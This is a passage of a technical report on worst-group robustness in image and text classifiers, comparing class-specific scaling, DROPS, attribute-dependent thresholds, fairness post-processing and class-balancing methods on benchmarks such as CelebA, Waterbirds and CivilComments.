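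For each floor c on average accuracy, the metric takes the best worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach while keeping average accuracy at or above c, or zero if no setting meets the floor. The paper integrates these values over c, approximating the integral with 1,000 evenly spaced floors. A second version uses unbiased accuracy in place of worst-group accuracy.

In the two-feature model, setting A has a robust coverage of 82.1% whether b starts at −1.5 or at 0, and removing β raises it to 96.2%. The measure therefore depends on the reliance and not on the offset, as it should. But it is a lopsided summary, because about 78 of the 82.1 points come from floors below 92.8%, the model's average accuracy at b = 0. Those points are just the best worst-group accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy at that setting. The part of the curve where the trade-off occurs contributes only about four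 points.

Robust coverage changes the ranking of the methods on CelebA. Class reweighting, which gives the rare class more weight in the training loss, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6%, with an average accuracy of 94.2%. Seo and Han's plots put that result on the standard model's curve, and the two models have almost the same robust coverage, at 82.9% and 83.0%. After scaling, their worst-group accuracies are 82.7% and 82.8%. Reweighting with a fixed factor therefore seems to give one point on the standard model's curve. Reaching the other points by reweighting would require training a new model for each factor.

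Before scaling, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%, against 34.5% for standard training. After scaling, it reached 82.9%, about the same as the scaled standard model. Its robust coverage was lower, at 77.3%, because its average accuracy never exceeded about 90%. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased one. Scaling raised its worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 78.7%, and its coverage was 74.1%. Neither method uses group labels in training. This Just Train Twice model's unscaled accuracy was six points below the 81.1% in the original paper, so a better-tuned version might have kept some advantage.

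Group DRO did better than all of these, with a robust coverage of 87.3% on CelebA. It also did better than standard training on Waterbirds (83.4% against 76.1%) and CivilComments (60.6% against 57.2%), but worse on FMoW (30.8% against 32.9%).

These coverage values are inconsistent with the accuracies printed next to them. By definition, coverage cannot exceed the best worst-group accuracy times the best average accuracy. For the scaled standard model on FMoW that ceiling is 35.7% × 53.1%, or about 19%, yet the reported coverage is 32.9%. On CelebA the ceiling is 79.3% and the reported coverage is 83.0%. The coverages were probably computed on different data from the test accuracies, most likely the validation set. The supplementary results contain a second set of values, called realized robust coverage, that stays below the ceilings. In this set, group DRO still leads standard training,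 by 81.0% to 75.9% on CelebA and by 78.6% to 69.0% on Waterbirds. Class reweighting does worse in this set, with 71.8% on CelebA, which weakens the claim that its curve and the standard model's are the same.

Choosing between checkpoints of a single model raises the same difficulty as choosing between methods. *ProME* (2026) points out that selecting a checkpoint by its worst-group accuracy before adjusting the classifier can reject the checkpoint that would have been best afterwards. The adjustment there is a refitted last layer, but the same reasoning applies to a threshold, because the score before adjustment includes an offset that the adjustment removes.

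### DROPS: factors from a worst-case class prior

Wei and colleagues arrived at class scaling from a different problem. They wanted a classifier that holds up when the class prior at test time is uncertain but probably not far from some target, such as equal classes. Their objective is

minimise over classifiers f: the maximum over class priors g within distance δ of the target of (sum over classes i of g_i × loss of f on class i)

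This can be read as a game in which an adversary picks the most harmful class prior within δ of the target. With δ = 0 and equal classes as the target, the objective is the mean loss over classes. With a very large δ, the adversary can put all the weight on the worst class. With intermediate values, the objective favors robustness to moderate shifts.

For any fixed g, the best classifier multiplies the probability of class i by g_i / π_i, where π_i is the training share. This is the class-prior correction again, with the adversary's prior as the new one. What remains is to find g, and the method, DROPS, does so on a validation set by repeating three steps:

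1. Update λ, a price on distance from the target. The price rises when the adversary's prior is further than δ from the target and falls when it is closer.
2. Update the adversary's prior. With equal classes as the target, g_i is proportional to exp(loss of class i / λ), so classes with high loss get more weight, and a low price makes the weights more extreme.
3. Rescale the model's probabilities by g_i / π_i and measure the class losses again.

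The final classifier averages the rescaled probabilities from all the rounds. Suppose the losses are 0.4 for blond and 0.1 for non-blond. The adversary then puts 65% of the weight on blond at λ = 0.5 and 95% at λ = 0.1. With CelebA's training shares, the 65% weight makes the blond factor about 10 times the non-blond one, compared with 5.7 times when correcting to equal classes.

The full procedure works well on the problem it was designed for. Wei and colleagues removed training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. Accuracy on the worst class was 36.0% after standard training, 63.2% after a correction based on the training class shares, and 71.6% with DROPS. Mean accuracy over the classes also rose, from 69.3% with standard training to 77.9% with the correction and 80.2% with DROPS. This experiment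 has no spurious attribute, and each class looks the same in training and testing, so rescaling classes addresses the whole problem.

On Waterbirds and CelebA they tuned a single factor on the validation set instead of running the three steps, because each dataset has only two classes. This makes the experiment nearly the same as Seo and Han's. Class losses alone would be a poor guide on CelebA anyway, because the many blond women would hide the failure on blond men. They used ResNet-50 on both benchmarks and averaged five runs. Each cell again gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

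| Benchmark | Standard | Standard, scaled | Group DRO | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 70.65 / 98.08 | 77.14 / 97.95 | 89.85 / 93.03 | 34% |
| CelebA | 44.89 / 95.33 | 79.44 / 90.67 | 88.21 / 92.59 | 80% |

The shares are about ten points lower than Seo and Han's on both benchmarks, but the contrast between the benchmarks is the same. The plain mean of the group accuracies follows the same pattern. Scaling recovers 81% of group DRO's gain in that mean on CelebA and 13% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure was also 13% in the other experiment, which used a different codebase and different baselines.

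On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 79.71% accuracy on the worst group and 87.78% on average. The scaled standard model also matched this worst-group accuracy, and its average was almost three points higher. On Waterbirds, where the threshold matters less, Just Train Twice reached 86.18% on the worst group, nine points ahead of the scaled model.

Wei and colleagues also applied per-class scaling to a model whose last layer had already been refit on group-balanced data. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 92.01% before scaling and 91.99% after, as one would expect if the refit had already put the threshold in the right place.

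### Whether robust training does more than move the threshold

Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling does not remove the bias from a model's features, and they suggest that existing training methods "may also not actually learn debiased representations, but rather focus on prediction adjustment". The abstract of a 2023 version of the work, *Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, makes the stronger claim that the gains of existing methods come mainly from trade-offs against average accuracy.

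On CelebA, the tables give fairly good support to the idea that class reweighting, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice only reach other points on the standard model's trade-off curve between worst-group and average accuracy. They do not support it for group DRO. Unscaled group DRO has 88.4% worst-group and 93.2% average accuracy, while the standard model scaled for its worst group has 82.1% and 92.2%. Group DRO is ahead on both, so it cannot simply be another point on that curve. It is also ahead in the DROPS results on CelebA, by nearly nine points on the worst group and two on the average.

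The two-feature model gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. In that model, Φ⁻¹ of worst-group accuracy equals α − β − |b|. If the chosen scaling factor removes the offset b, scaling raises this value by |b|, to α − β. Applying this to Seo and Han's averages splits the step from standard training to group DRO into a change in α − β and a change in |b|, both in units of the logit's noise.

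| Benchmark | Reduction in \|b\| | Rise in α − β | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 1.28 | 0.32 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.13 | 0.33 | 45% |
| CivilComments | 0.26 | 0.09 | 83% |

By this calculation, group DRO improved α − β by about the same amount on CelebA and Waterbirds, although the recovered shares are 90% and 45%. As in the worked example, the shares differ mainly because the standard models started with different offsets. A high recovered share therefore does not imply that robust training left the rest of the model unchanged.

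The numbers are rough because they come from only three runs per method and the calculation assumes equal noise in every group. A change of one standard deviation in the scaled CelebA accuracy would move the 0.32 by about 0.13. The DROPS results, which don't include a scaled group DRO model, give a rise in α − β of at least 0.36 on CelebA and 0.53 on Waterbirds.

A rise in α − β could mean a stronger core feature or a weaker spurious one, and the CelebA results hint at a weaker spurious one. With both models scaled for their worst group, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 7.6 points higher than the standard model's, but its unbiased accuracy is only 1.2 points higher (92.3% against 91.1%). Unbiased accuracy averages the four groups, so their total rise is 4.8 points, which means the other three groups together lost almost three points. A larger α would have raised accuracy in every group.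 A smaller β raises it in the groups where the attribute misleads and lowers it in those where the attribute helps, which seems to be roughly what happened, possibly along with a small loss in α.

Group DRO loses its advantage at the end of the curve where average accuracy is highest. The standard model can reach an average accuracy of 95.8% on CelebA and 97.5% on Waterbirds, while group DRO reaches at most 93.9% and 97.1%. Gender helps predict hair colour in CelebA, so a model that uses it less should lose some average accuracy. But group DRO also needs strong regularisation, which can lower average accuracy without changing how the model uses gender, and the curves alone can't distinguish these explanations.

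## Thresholds that depend on the spurious attribute

A single scaling factor adds the same constant to the blond logit of every photograph, so it can't undo a shift that differs between men and women, but a separate threshold for each attribute value can. Menon and colleagues arrived at this correction by asking which part of a standard network causes the failure on rare groups. If the features mix blond men up with non-blond men, no adjustment after training will separate them, but a simple fix should exist if the features keep the groups apart and only the classification layer goes wrong.

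### Features that separate the groups, logits that sit too low or too high

Menon and colleagues plotted the features of a standard model with t-SNE, which places similar examples near each other in two dimensions. Examples of the same group clustered together reasonably well. This is fairly weak evidence that the features are usable, because a t-SNE plot doesn't show whether a linear layer could exploit the clusters. They also plotted the logits of each group and found a consistent shift between groups. They conclude that in certain settings the bias lies only in the classification layers, where, according to their abstract, it can "manifest as structured prediction shifts for rare subgroups".

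A consistent shift is easy to correct. Where the usual rule compares the logit f(x) with zero, the corrected rule is

predict the positive class when f(x) > t_a(x)

where a(x) is the attribute value of the input and t_a(x) is the threshold for that value. The thresholds have to come from validation data, because a large network that fits every training example already has perfect accuracy in every training group, which leaves no error there to correct.

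The thresholds are simple to find because each can be set separately. The threshold for women affects only blond and non-blond women, and moving it raises accuracy for one group and lowers it for the other, so the best setting is where the two accuracies are equal. Their accuracy at that point depends only on how well the logit ranks blond women above non-blond women. The same holds for men.

Menon and colleagues' other correction freezes the features and refits the classification layer, for example on data with fewer examples from the dominant groups. They report that correcting a model after training was competitive with methods that change the training.

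Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger standard models had lower average test error, down to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, while worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Menon and colleagues found that with a correction, worst-group error can also fall as the model grows. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that across image and text networks, making a standard model larger never hurt worst-group performance and sometimes helped, even without a correction. Larger pretrained networks did consistently better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

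In the two-feature model, there are cases where a larger network could improve worst-group accuracy only after a threshold correction. If the larger network raises the core strength α from 1.5 to 2 and the spurious strength β from 0.5 to 1, worst-group accuracy with the best single threshold is Φ(α − β), which stays at 84.1%. With a separate threshold for each attribute value that cancels β, it is Φ(α), which rises from 93.3% to 97.7%. If the larger network raised only α, worst-group accuracy would also improve without the correction, which is closer to what Pham and colleagues saw.

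### Cancelling the spurious term

In the two-feature model, the logit is z = αy + βa + b + ε. Adding the offset −βa − b leaves αy + ε, so every group has accuracy Φ(α), which is 97.7% when α = 2. The offset is equivalent to a threshold of b + βa. In setting A, which imitates CelebA, this threshold is −0.5 for women and −2.5 for men.

In setting A, thresholds that depend on the spurious attribute raise worst-group accuracy from 84.1% with the best single threshold to 97.7%, and average accuracy from 92.8% to 97.7%. When chosen to maximise average accuracy instead, they give 98.7% on average and 85.8% on blond men, compared with 98.3% and 41.7% for a single threshold chosen the same way. They improve the whole trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy, which changing a single threshold cannot do.

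Setting B, which imitates Waterbirds, gains even more from the second threshold. A single threshold could raise its worst-group accuracy only to 75.8%, because the two weak groups need opposite corrections. Logits are too low for waterbirds on land and too high for landbirds on water. With one threshold per background, the land threshold can drop to −1.5 while the water threshold rises to 1.1, and worst-group accuracy reaches 97.7%. These changes somewhat lower accuracy on the groups whose background matches the bird, but those groups started above 99.9%.

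### Whether a cancelled response counts as less reliance

Whether the system now relies on gender less depends on which output is measured. In setting A, otherwise identical photographs of a woman and a man have logits that differ by 2, but their thresholds also differ by 2, so both get the same label. If the output is the final label, the response to gender has disappeared, which is a good reason to say that the system relies on gender less. This is also the reason that matters most to the people in the photographs, since men and women with the same hair colour now face the same error rate.

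One objection to gender-specific thresholds is that the network still responds to gender exactly as before, and the system now also uses gender explicitly to choose the threshold. Recording the wrong gender for a photograph can therefore change its label, which cannot happen with a single threshold. In setting A, the label changes for any photograph with a logit between −2.5 and −0.5. This range covers about 48% of blond men and non-blond women, 2% of blond women and non-blond men, and 23% of the whole dataset.

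The cancellation is also incomplete when the cue varies in strength from picture to picture. In the set-up that Sagawa and colleagues used, the spurious feature has noise of its own, as it would if some lakes looked more like lakes than others. An offset removes the feature's average effect but leaves its noise in the logit. A classifier that gave the feature no weight would lose both. If a quarter of the noise variance in setting A came from the spurious feature, dropping the feature would raise α from 2 to 2.31, and accuracy in every group would be 99.0% instead of 97.7%. (The worked example ignored this by holding the noise fixed when it set β to zero.)

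So the system as a whole relies less on the spurious attribute, as long as the attribute values it uses are correct. But the result is not evidence that the network has learned to ignore the attribute.

### Estimating the attribute

The attribute of a new photograph is usually not recorded, so Seo and Han's attribute-specific scaling uses a second classifier to predict it. They split the validation set by attribute value and search each part separately for its best class factors. Each test example then gets the factors for its predicted attribute value.

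Their other variant uses clusters instead of predicting the attribute. It runs K-means on the features of the validation set to form 20 clusters, then finds the best factors for each cluster. A test example gets the factors of the cluster it falls into. If the features group images by background, the clusters roughly substitute for the attribute.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the same standard models under each kind of scaling, with unscaled group DRO for comparison.

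| Benchmark | Standard | One factor | Factors by attribute | Factors by cluster | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 81.6 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 88.0 |

With a separate factor for each value of the spurious attribute, the standard models match group DRO on both benchmarks. They recover 100% of its gain in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 111% on Waterbirds, compared with 90% and 45% when they use a single factor.

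On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises 5.3 points with one factor and 13.0 with two. Setting B illustrates why. The unweighted mean of the four group accuracies barely changed with one factor, but it rises from 89.4% to 92.5% with factors that depend on the attribute, the same as group DRO. On CelebA, the first threshold had already fixed most of the problem, and the second added only 5.7 points.

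The attribute classifier needs few labels. Seo and Han attribute this to spurious cues being easy for networks to learn. With gender labels on 0.1% of the CelebA training set, about 160 photographs, the classifier identified gender correctly in 92.6% of test images, and worst-group accuracy was 88.4%. With labels on the whole training set, the classifier was correct in 98.4% of test images, and worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. Worst-group accuracy varies by two or three points between runs, so the experiment can't distinguish 88.4% from 89.1%.

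An error rate of 7% in the attribute does little damage in Seo and Han's CelebA model because the spurious shift there seems to be much smaller than in setting A. In the two-feature model, a wrong attribute doubles the shift instead of cancelling it, so accuracy on a misjudged example from a conflicting group is Φ(α − 2β), which is only 50% in setting A. For the CelebA model, if accuracy is Φ(α − β) = 82.8% with one factor and Φ(α) = 88.5% with attribute factors, then α is about 1.2 and β about 0.25, and misjudging 7% of the images lowers accuracy by roughly one point.

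The cluster variant needs more labelled data. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, its worst-group accuracy was only 60.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points, against 79.2% for one factor per class. Splitting that sample into 20 clusters leaves about ten photographs in each, and most clusters contain no blond men to tune on. On Waterbirds, Seo and Han found that worst-group accuracy rises with the number of clusters at first and levels off above ten.

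Cluster factors also lower average accuracy. When chosen for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, they give an average of 94.1%, compared with 97.2% for the standard model with one factor and 95.8% for group DRO. On CelebA the averages are 91.5%, 92.2% and 93.2%, in the same order. Robust coverage, which summarises the trade-off curve, rises only from 83.0% to 83.4% on CelebA, so the clusters mostly improve an extreme point of the curve there. Factors set by attribute improve the whole curve, with a coverage of about 87%, the same as group DRO's.

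On CivilComments, using a separate factor for each cluster raised worst-group accuracy from 65.5% with one factor to 67.0%, just below group DRO's 67.7%. On the satellite benchmark FMoW, it changed worst-group accuracy by half a point. The groups in FMoW are regions, and clusters of buildings and land use may not match them.

### Separate thresholds for protected groups

Research on algorithmic fairness reached the same device earlier, with race or sex as the attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to adjust any trained predictor, using each person's membership of a protected group, so that it meets their criterion for non-discrimination. One form of the criterion is equalized odds, which requires that for each true label y,

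P(predict positive | attribute a, label y) is the same for every a

In this literature, a "group" is everyone with the same attribute value, whatever their label. In this report's terms, equalized odds on CelebA means that accuracy is the same for blond men and blond women, and the same for non-blond men and non-blond women. In setting A, the larger of these two accuracy gaps is 62 points for the standard model, 16 with the best single threshold, and zero with a separate threshold for each gender.

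Hardt and colleagues call their criterion oblivious because it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true label and the attribute. It therefore can't distinguish a model that never used gender from one that uses gender but has a threshold that cancels the effect, if both make errors at the same rates. Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation.

The best thresholds for equalized odds and for worst-group accuracy can still differ. If the model ranks people less accurately in one protected group than in another, strict equality lowers performance in the better-served group to match. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) points out that this can mean randomising some of that group's predictions. Doing so doesn't improve worst-group accuracy, because lowering the accuracy of a group that isn't the worst never raises the minimum. Cruz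 and Hardt also let the error rates differ by up to a chosen amount r, and find the best thresholds for each r with a linear program.

Cruz and Hardt's main result compares separate thresholds with methods that change the data or the training. Hundreds of papers had reported improvements over thresholds, but Cruz and Hardt argue that two flaws undermined these comparisons. The competing methods often started from different base models, so a gain could come from a better model and be unrelated to fairness. The thresholds also usually had to satisfy strict equality, while the competing methods met a looser constraint.

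Unprocessing addresses both flaws. It takes a model already constrained by a fairness method and chooses new group-specific thresholds to maximize accuracy, with no fairness constraint. The result shows how good the underlying scores are. One can then pick the most accurate model from the whole collection and set thresholds on it for any desired r.

The comparison covers five prediction tasks from US census survey data, such as income and employment, and one dataset on medical spending, with over 11,000 models in total. Each census task had 1,000 models, 50 each of 20 kinds. The kinds were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone or combined with one of several fairness methods. On every dataset, applying thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of r, within 95% confidence intervals.

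On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model combined gradient boosting with a fairness method. A fairness method can therefore produce better scores, but separate thresholds for each group still set the trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates.

Cruz and Hardt think the result is unsurprising, because Hardt and colleagues had already proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error, setting thresholds on them is close to optimal among all predictors with equal error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on tables of survey answers with hundreds of thousands of rows. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where the theorem's condition is less likely to hold. A network trained on 162,770 photographs, of which only 1,387 show blond men, may have scores for those men that are far from the best possible.

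Seo and Han's results also allow a comparison in which both models get the same adjustment, because they applied cluster factors to group DRO as well as to standard training. With those factors, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% on CelebA and 90.8% on Waterbirds, against 87.2% and 89.3% for standard training. Its average accuracy at those settings was also about two points higher on both benchmarks. So better thresholds haven't removed group DRO's lead.

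However, the lead is much smaller with cluster factors than when both models had one factor per class. In units of the logit's noise, it falls from 0.32 to 0.15 on CelebA and from 0.33 to 0.09 on Waterbirds. Under the two-feature model, cluster factors can cancel a spurious shift but can't strengthen the core feature, so most of the original lead probably came from a smaller β. With three runs per method and standard deviations of up to 2.3 points, the remaining lead might be due to chance on either benchmark.

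### Legal limits and missing labels

Where the attribute is race or sex, the law may forbid these thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the threshold rule does this. Some legal scholars have argued that using the protected attribute only during training is less exposed to a charge of unequal treatment than altering people's scores afterwards. If so, a company could have a legal reason to prefer robust training even where separate thresholds give the same accuracy. Setting thresholds by an estimate of the attribute, or by clusters that happen to follow race, doesn't obviously avoid the legal problem.

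The law does not prevent attribute-specific thresholds when the attribute describes the recording rather than a person. Wei and colleagues suggest using their scaling method this way, with a separate set of factors for each device or sensor type. The type is usually known at test time, and the class shares can be computed separately for each. When the attribute is the background of a bird photograph, an estimate of it is enough to choose the threshold.

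Thresholds that depend on the attribute are harder to use when nobody has identified the shortcut. Without attribute labels, there is no data to train the estimator on and no way to choose factors for the worst group. Clustering the features removes the need for the estimator but not for the labelled validation set. Setting a threshold for each known background also leaves no threshold for a bird on a new background, such as snow.

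## Balancing the classes instead of the groups

A class-prior correction can also be made during training, by making the classes equally common in the training data or giving the rarer class more weight in the loss. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, this would give the same result as standard training followed by the log-prior correction, which on CelebA adds 1.73 to the logit. Real networks don't fully meet these conditions, and balancing during training can also change the features and the last-layer weights.

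### Three ways to balance, and their effect on the groups

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte et al., 2024) compares three ways of balancing classes. Subsetting discards random examples from the larger classes before training until every class is the size of the smallest. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws each training example by first picking a class, with all classes equally likely, and then picking an example from that class. Upweighting keeps the original sampling and multiplies the loss on the rarer class by the ratio of the class sizes, which is 3.3 on Waterbirds, 5.7 on CelebA and 7.9 on CivilComments. Upsampling and upweighting minimise the same expected loss, up to a constant factor.

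None of these methods uses the attribute, but all of them change the group shares, because every group lies inside one class. Whatever factor applies to blond people applies to blond men. These shares follow from the group counts:

| Benchmark | Group | Share in training set | Share with equal classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| | landbird, water | 3.8% | 2.5% |
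| | waterbird, land | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird, water | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| | non-blond, male | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | blond, female | 14.1% | 47.1% |
| | blond, male | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments | neutral, no identity | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| | neutral, identity | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| | toxic, no identity | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| | toxic, identity | 6.6% | 29.1% |

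Balancing the classes comes close to balancing the groups on CivilComments, but on CelebA it leaves blond men at under 3% of the data. On Waterbirds, it doubles the share of waterbirds on land but cuts the share of landbirds on water by a third. It changes nothing on MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal.

Balancing the classes doesn't change the mix of groups inside each class, so the link between label and attribute remains. Blond women in CelebA outnumber blond men 16 to 1 both before and after balancing. Gender also predicts the label better after balancing, because the share of women who are blond rises from 24% to 65%. Guessing hair colour from gender alone is then right 71% of the time, against 50% for a constant guess.

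### Simple balancing against robust training

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares subsetting and upsampling, by class and by group, with Just Train Twice and group DRO. For each method, they tried 50 random hyperparameter settings with five runs each and kept the setting with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives test worst-group accuracy in percent.

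| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Classes upsampled | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes subset | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups upsampled | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups subset | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

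Averaged over the benchmarks, upsampling the classes scored 2.1 points higher than Just Train Twice, and it trains only one network. Compared with group DRO, class upsampling has a recovered share of 72% on CivilComments and 4% on MultiNLI, which is expected given how balancing the classes changes the group proportions. The recovered shares on CelebA and Waterbirds are 44% and 38%, but these mean little because the gaps in their denominators are only 7.2 and 1.6 points, while standard deviations between runs reach 3.7.

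Liu and colleagues also add a caveat to their main results that simple label balancing reaches about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO on CivilComments. Just Train Twice's 95% recovered share on that benchmark, its highest, is therefore poor evidence that the method finds examples where the shortcut fails.

Group DRO has its clearest lead on MultiNLI, 8.4 points over the next best method. Negation words appear in only 7% of the sentence pairs in this dataset, and subsetting to equal groups keeps about 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that equalising the groups is too drastic here, because the network loses more from having less data than it gains from removing the correlation.

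MultiNLI also shows how noisy the comparison is. Class subsetting removes only 309 of its 206,175 sentence pairs, which should make no difference, yet it scored 2.7 points below standard training.

The standard models in this table have much higher worst-group accuracy than those in other papers, with 79.7% on CelebA against 34.5% for Seo and Han's. Tuning probably explains most of the difference. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, standard training lost 15.6 points of worst-group accuracy on average over the benchmarks. A search over 50 settings and every epoch, scored on the worst group, can select a model whose threshold happens to suit that group, which would provide part of the gain from a scaling factor before one is applied.

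### Running balanced training to completion

Class subsetting did worse than standard training on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that randomly removing examples may leave too few from the worst group. LaBonte and colleagues found that the harm depends on which class the rare group is in. Blond men are in CelebA's smaller class, so subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and triples their share. Landbirds on water are in the larger class in Waterbirds, and subsetting cuts them from 184 to about 56.

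LaBonte et al. used standard hyperparameters and no early stopping. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network (ConvNeXt-V2) on Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT on CivilComments until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but it then collapsed and ended no higher than without any balancing. With subsetting, worst-group accuracy did not collapse on CelebA, where subsetting was the best method at 74.1%, but it fell on Waterbirds.

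LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. An upsampled CelebA run draws each photograph of a blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one, so a long run can memorise those few faces. Idrissi and colleagues give a related reason from linear models. When trained without regularisation, a linear classifier that can separate its training data converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Its position depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, and giving some of them more weight doesn't move it, though deleting examples can. If deep networks behave similarly, a class-prior correction in the loss loses its effect as the network fits its data, whereas the same correction at the output is permanent.

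Discarding part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one to match had the highest worst-group accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. It reached 81.1% on Waterbirds, with landbirds cut to twice the number of waterbirds, and 77.6% on CivilComments, with the larger class cut to three times the smaller. On all three benchmarks, choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, picked the same method as choosing by worst-group accuracy.

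Groups still differ somewhat after the classes are balanced. For each group, LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the features and took its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where the group's features spread most. Within each class, the rarer group's largest eigenvalue was at least as big as the more common group's, except once, in one CelebA run. In every run on CelebA and CivilComments, the class with the larger ratio between these eigenvalues also had the wider accuracy gap between its groups.

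In the two-feature model, this would make the logits noisier for rare groups if the extra spread lies along the direction the last layer uses, which the eigenvalue doesn't establish. It would weaken the assumption of equal noise in every group, and neither a class weight nor a single offset could remove the difference in noise.

### Refitting the last layer on equal classes

Classes can also be balanced after the features have been learned. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) retrained the last layer with the classes drawn equally often. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.9% after retraining with the natural class shares, 73.7% with equal classes and 87.0% with equal groups. The corresponding figures were 57.6%, 80.4% and 81.8% on CivilComments, and 64.6%, 64.7% and 70.8% on MultiNLI. Relative to natural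 class shares, equal classes therefore gave 71% of the gain from equal groups on CelebA, 94% on CivilComments and 2% on MultiNLI.

They also kept the classes equal and the total amount of data fixed while varying how much of it came from the worst group. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 63.8% for the standard model, 75.3% with 2.5% of the available worst-group examples, and 76.1% with all of them. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 44.1%, 61.1% and 88.7%. Class balance therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain on CivilComments and well under half of it on CelebA.

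LaBonte and colleagues also trained a class-balanced network on 95% of the ordinary training set and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, again with equal classes. Compared with class-balanced training on the whole set, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 80.7% on CivilComments and from 66.3% to 74.1% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy did not change on Waterbirds and fell by three points on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" because both parts of the split have the same skewed group shares and the procedure uses no extra data or labels. They left its cause as an open question. Refitting on the data that had already trained the network gave almost no gain.

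### An explanation that failed

Hill and colleagues first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class mean late in training. Waterbirds on water make up 95% of the waterbird class, so the class mean would lie close to them, and a last layer fitted to such means would favour the common groups. The features of held-out examples don't collapse, so refitting the last layer on them would account for the real spread of the rare groups. Gradient descent on the logistic loss would then move the new layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the best worst-group accuracy under certain conditions on the data.

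To test the first half, they measured

NC₁ = (1 / number of classes) × trace(Σ_within × Σ_between⁺)

where Σ_within is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_between is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. The value goes to zero as the features collapse. Computing it exactly for BERT on CivilComments would take 425 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from a few random vectors, which takes about 4 MiB. On all four benchmarks the value dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

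The second half of the explanation did no better. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted layer was still some way from the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. Collapse might still occur with much longer training, but it can't explain gains that appear without it.

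### Varying the balance in both stages

Their second explanation was that the refit helps when its data have better-balanced groups than the network's training data. To test this, they removed examples until each class had a chosen group ratio, meaning the number of examples in its rarer group divided by the number in its more common group. They varied this ratio separately for the first stage and the refit, using the values 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they also trained the standard models on the data they held out when training the other models.

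Refitting gave a clear gain only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the first-stage data, and it hurt when the ratio was lower. A layer refitted at a given ratio scored about as well as a standard model trained at that ratio, especially on CivilComments. The worst-group accuracies of standard and refitted models were also strongly correlated, with average coefficients above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA.

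The coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is calculated from five pairs of accuracies and measures whether the two accuracies rise together, not whether the refit does better. The refit's ratio is fixed within each coefficient, so the first-stage ratio presumably varies. A high coefficient would then mean that the balance of the data used to learn the features still matters after a refit.

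The design may also explain why CelebA and MultiNLI came out lower. In the paper's list of groups, the rarer group in each CelebA class is men, and in each MultiNLI class it is sentences with negation. Giving every class the same ratio therefore removes the correlation between attribute and label at every setting, and the ratio only controls how rare the attribute is. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the rarer groups are those where the attribute conflicts with the label, so a low ratio creates a strong shortcut.

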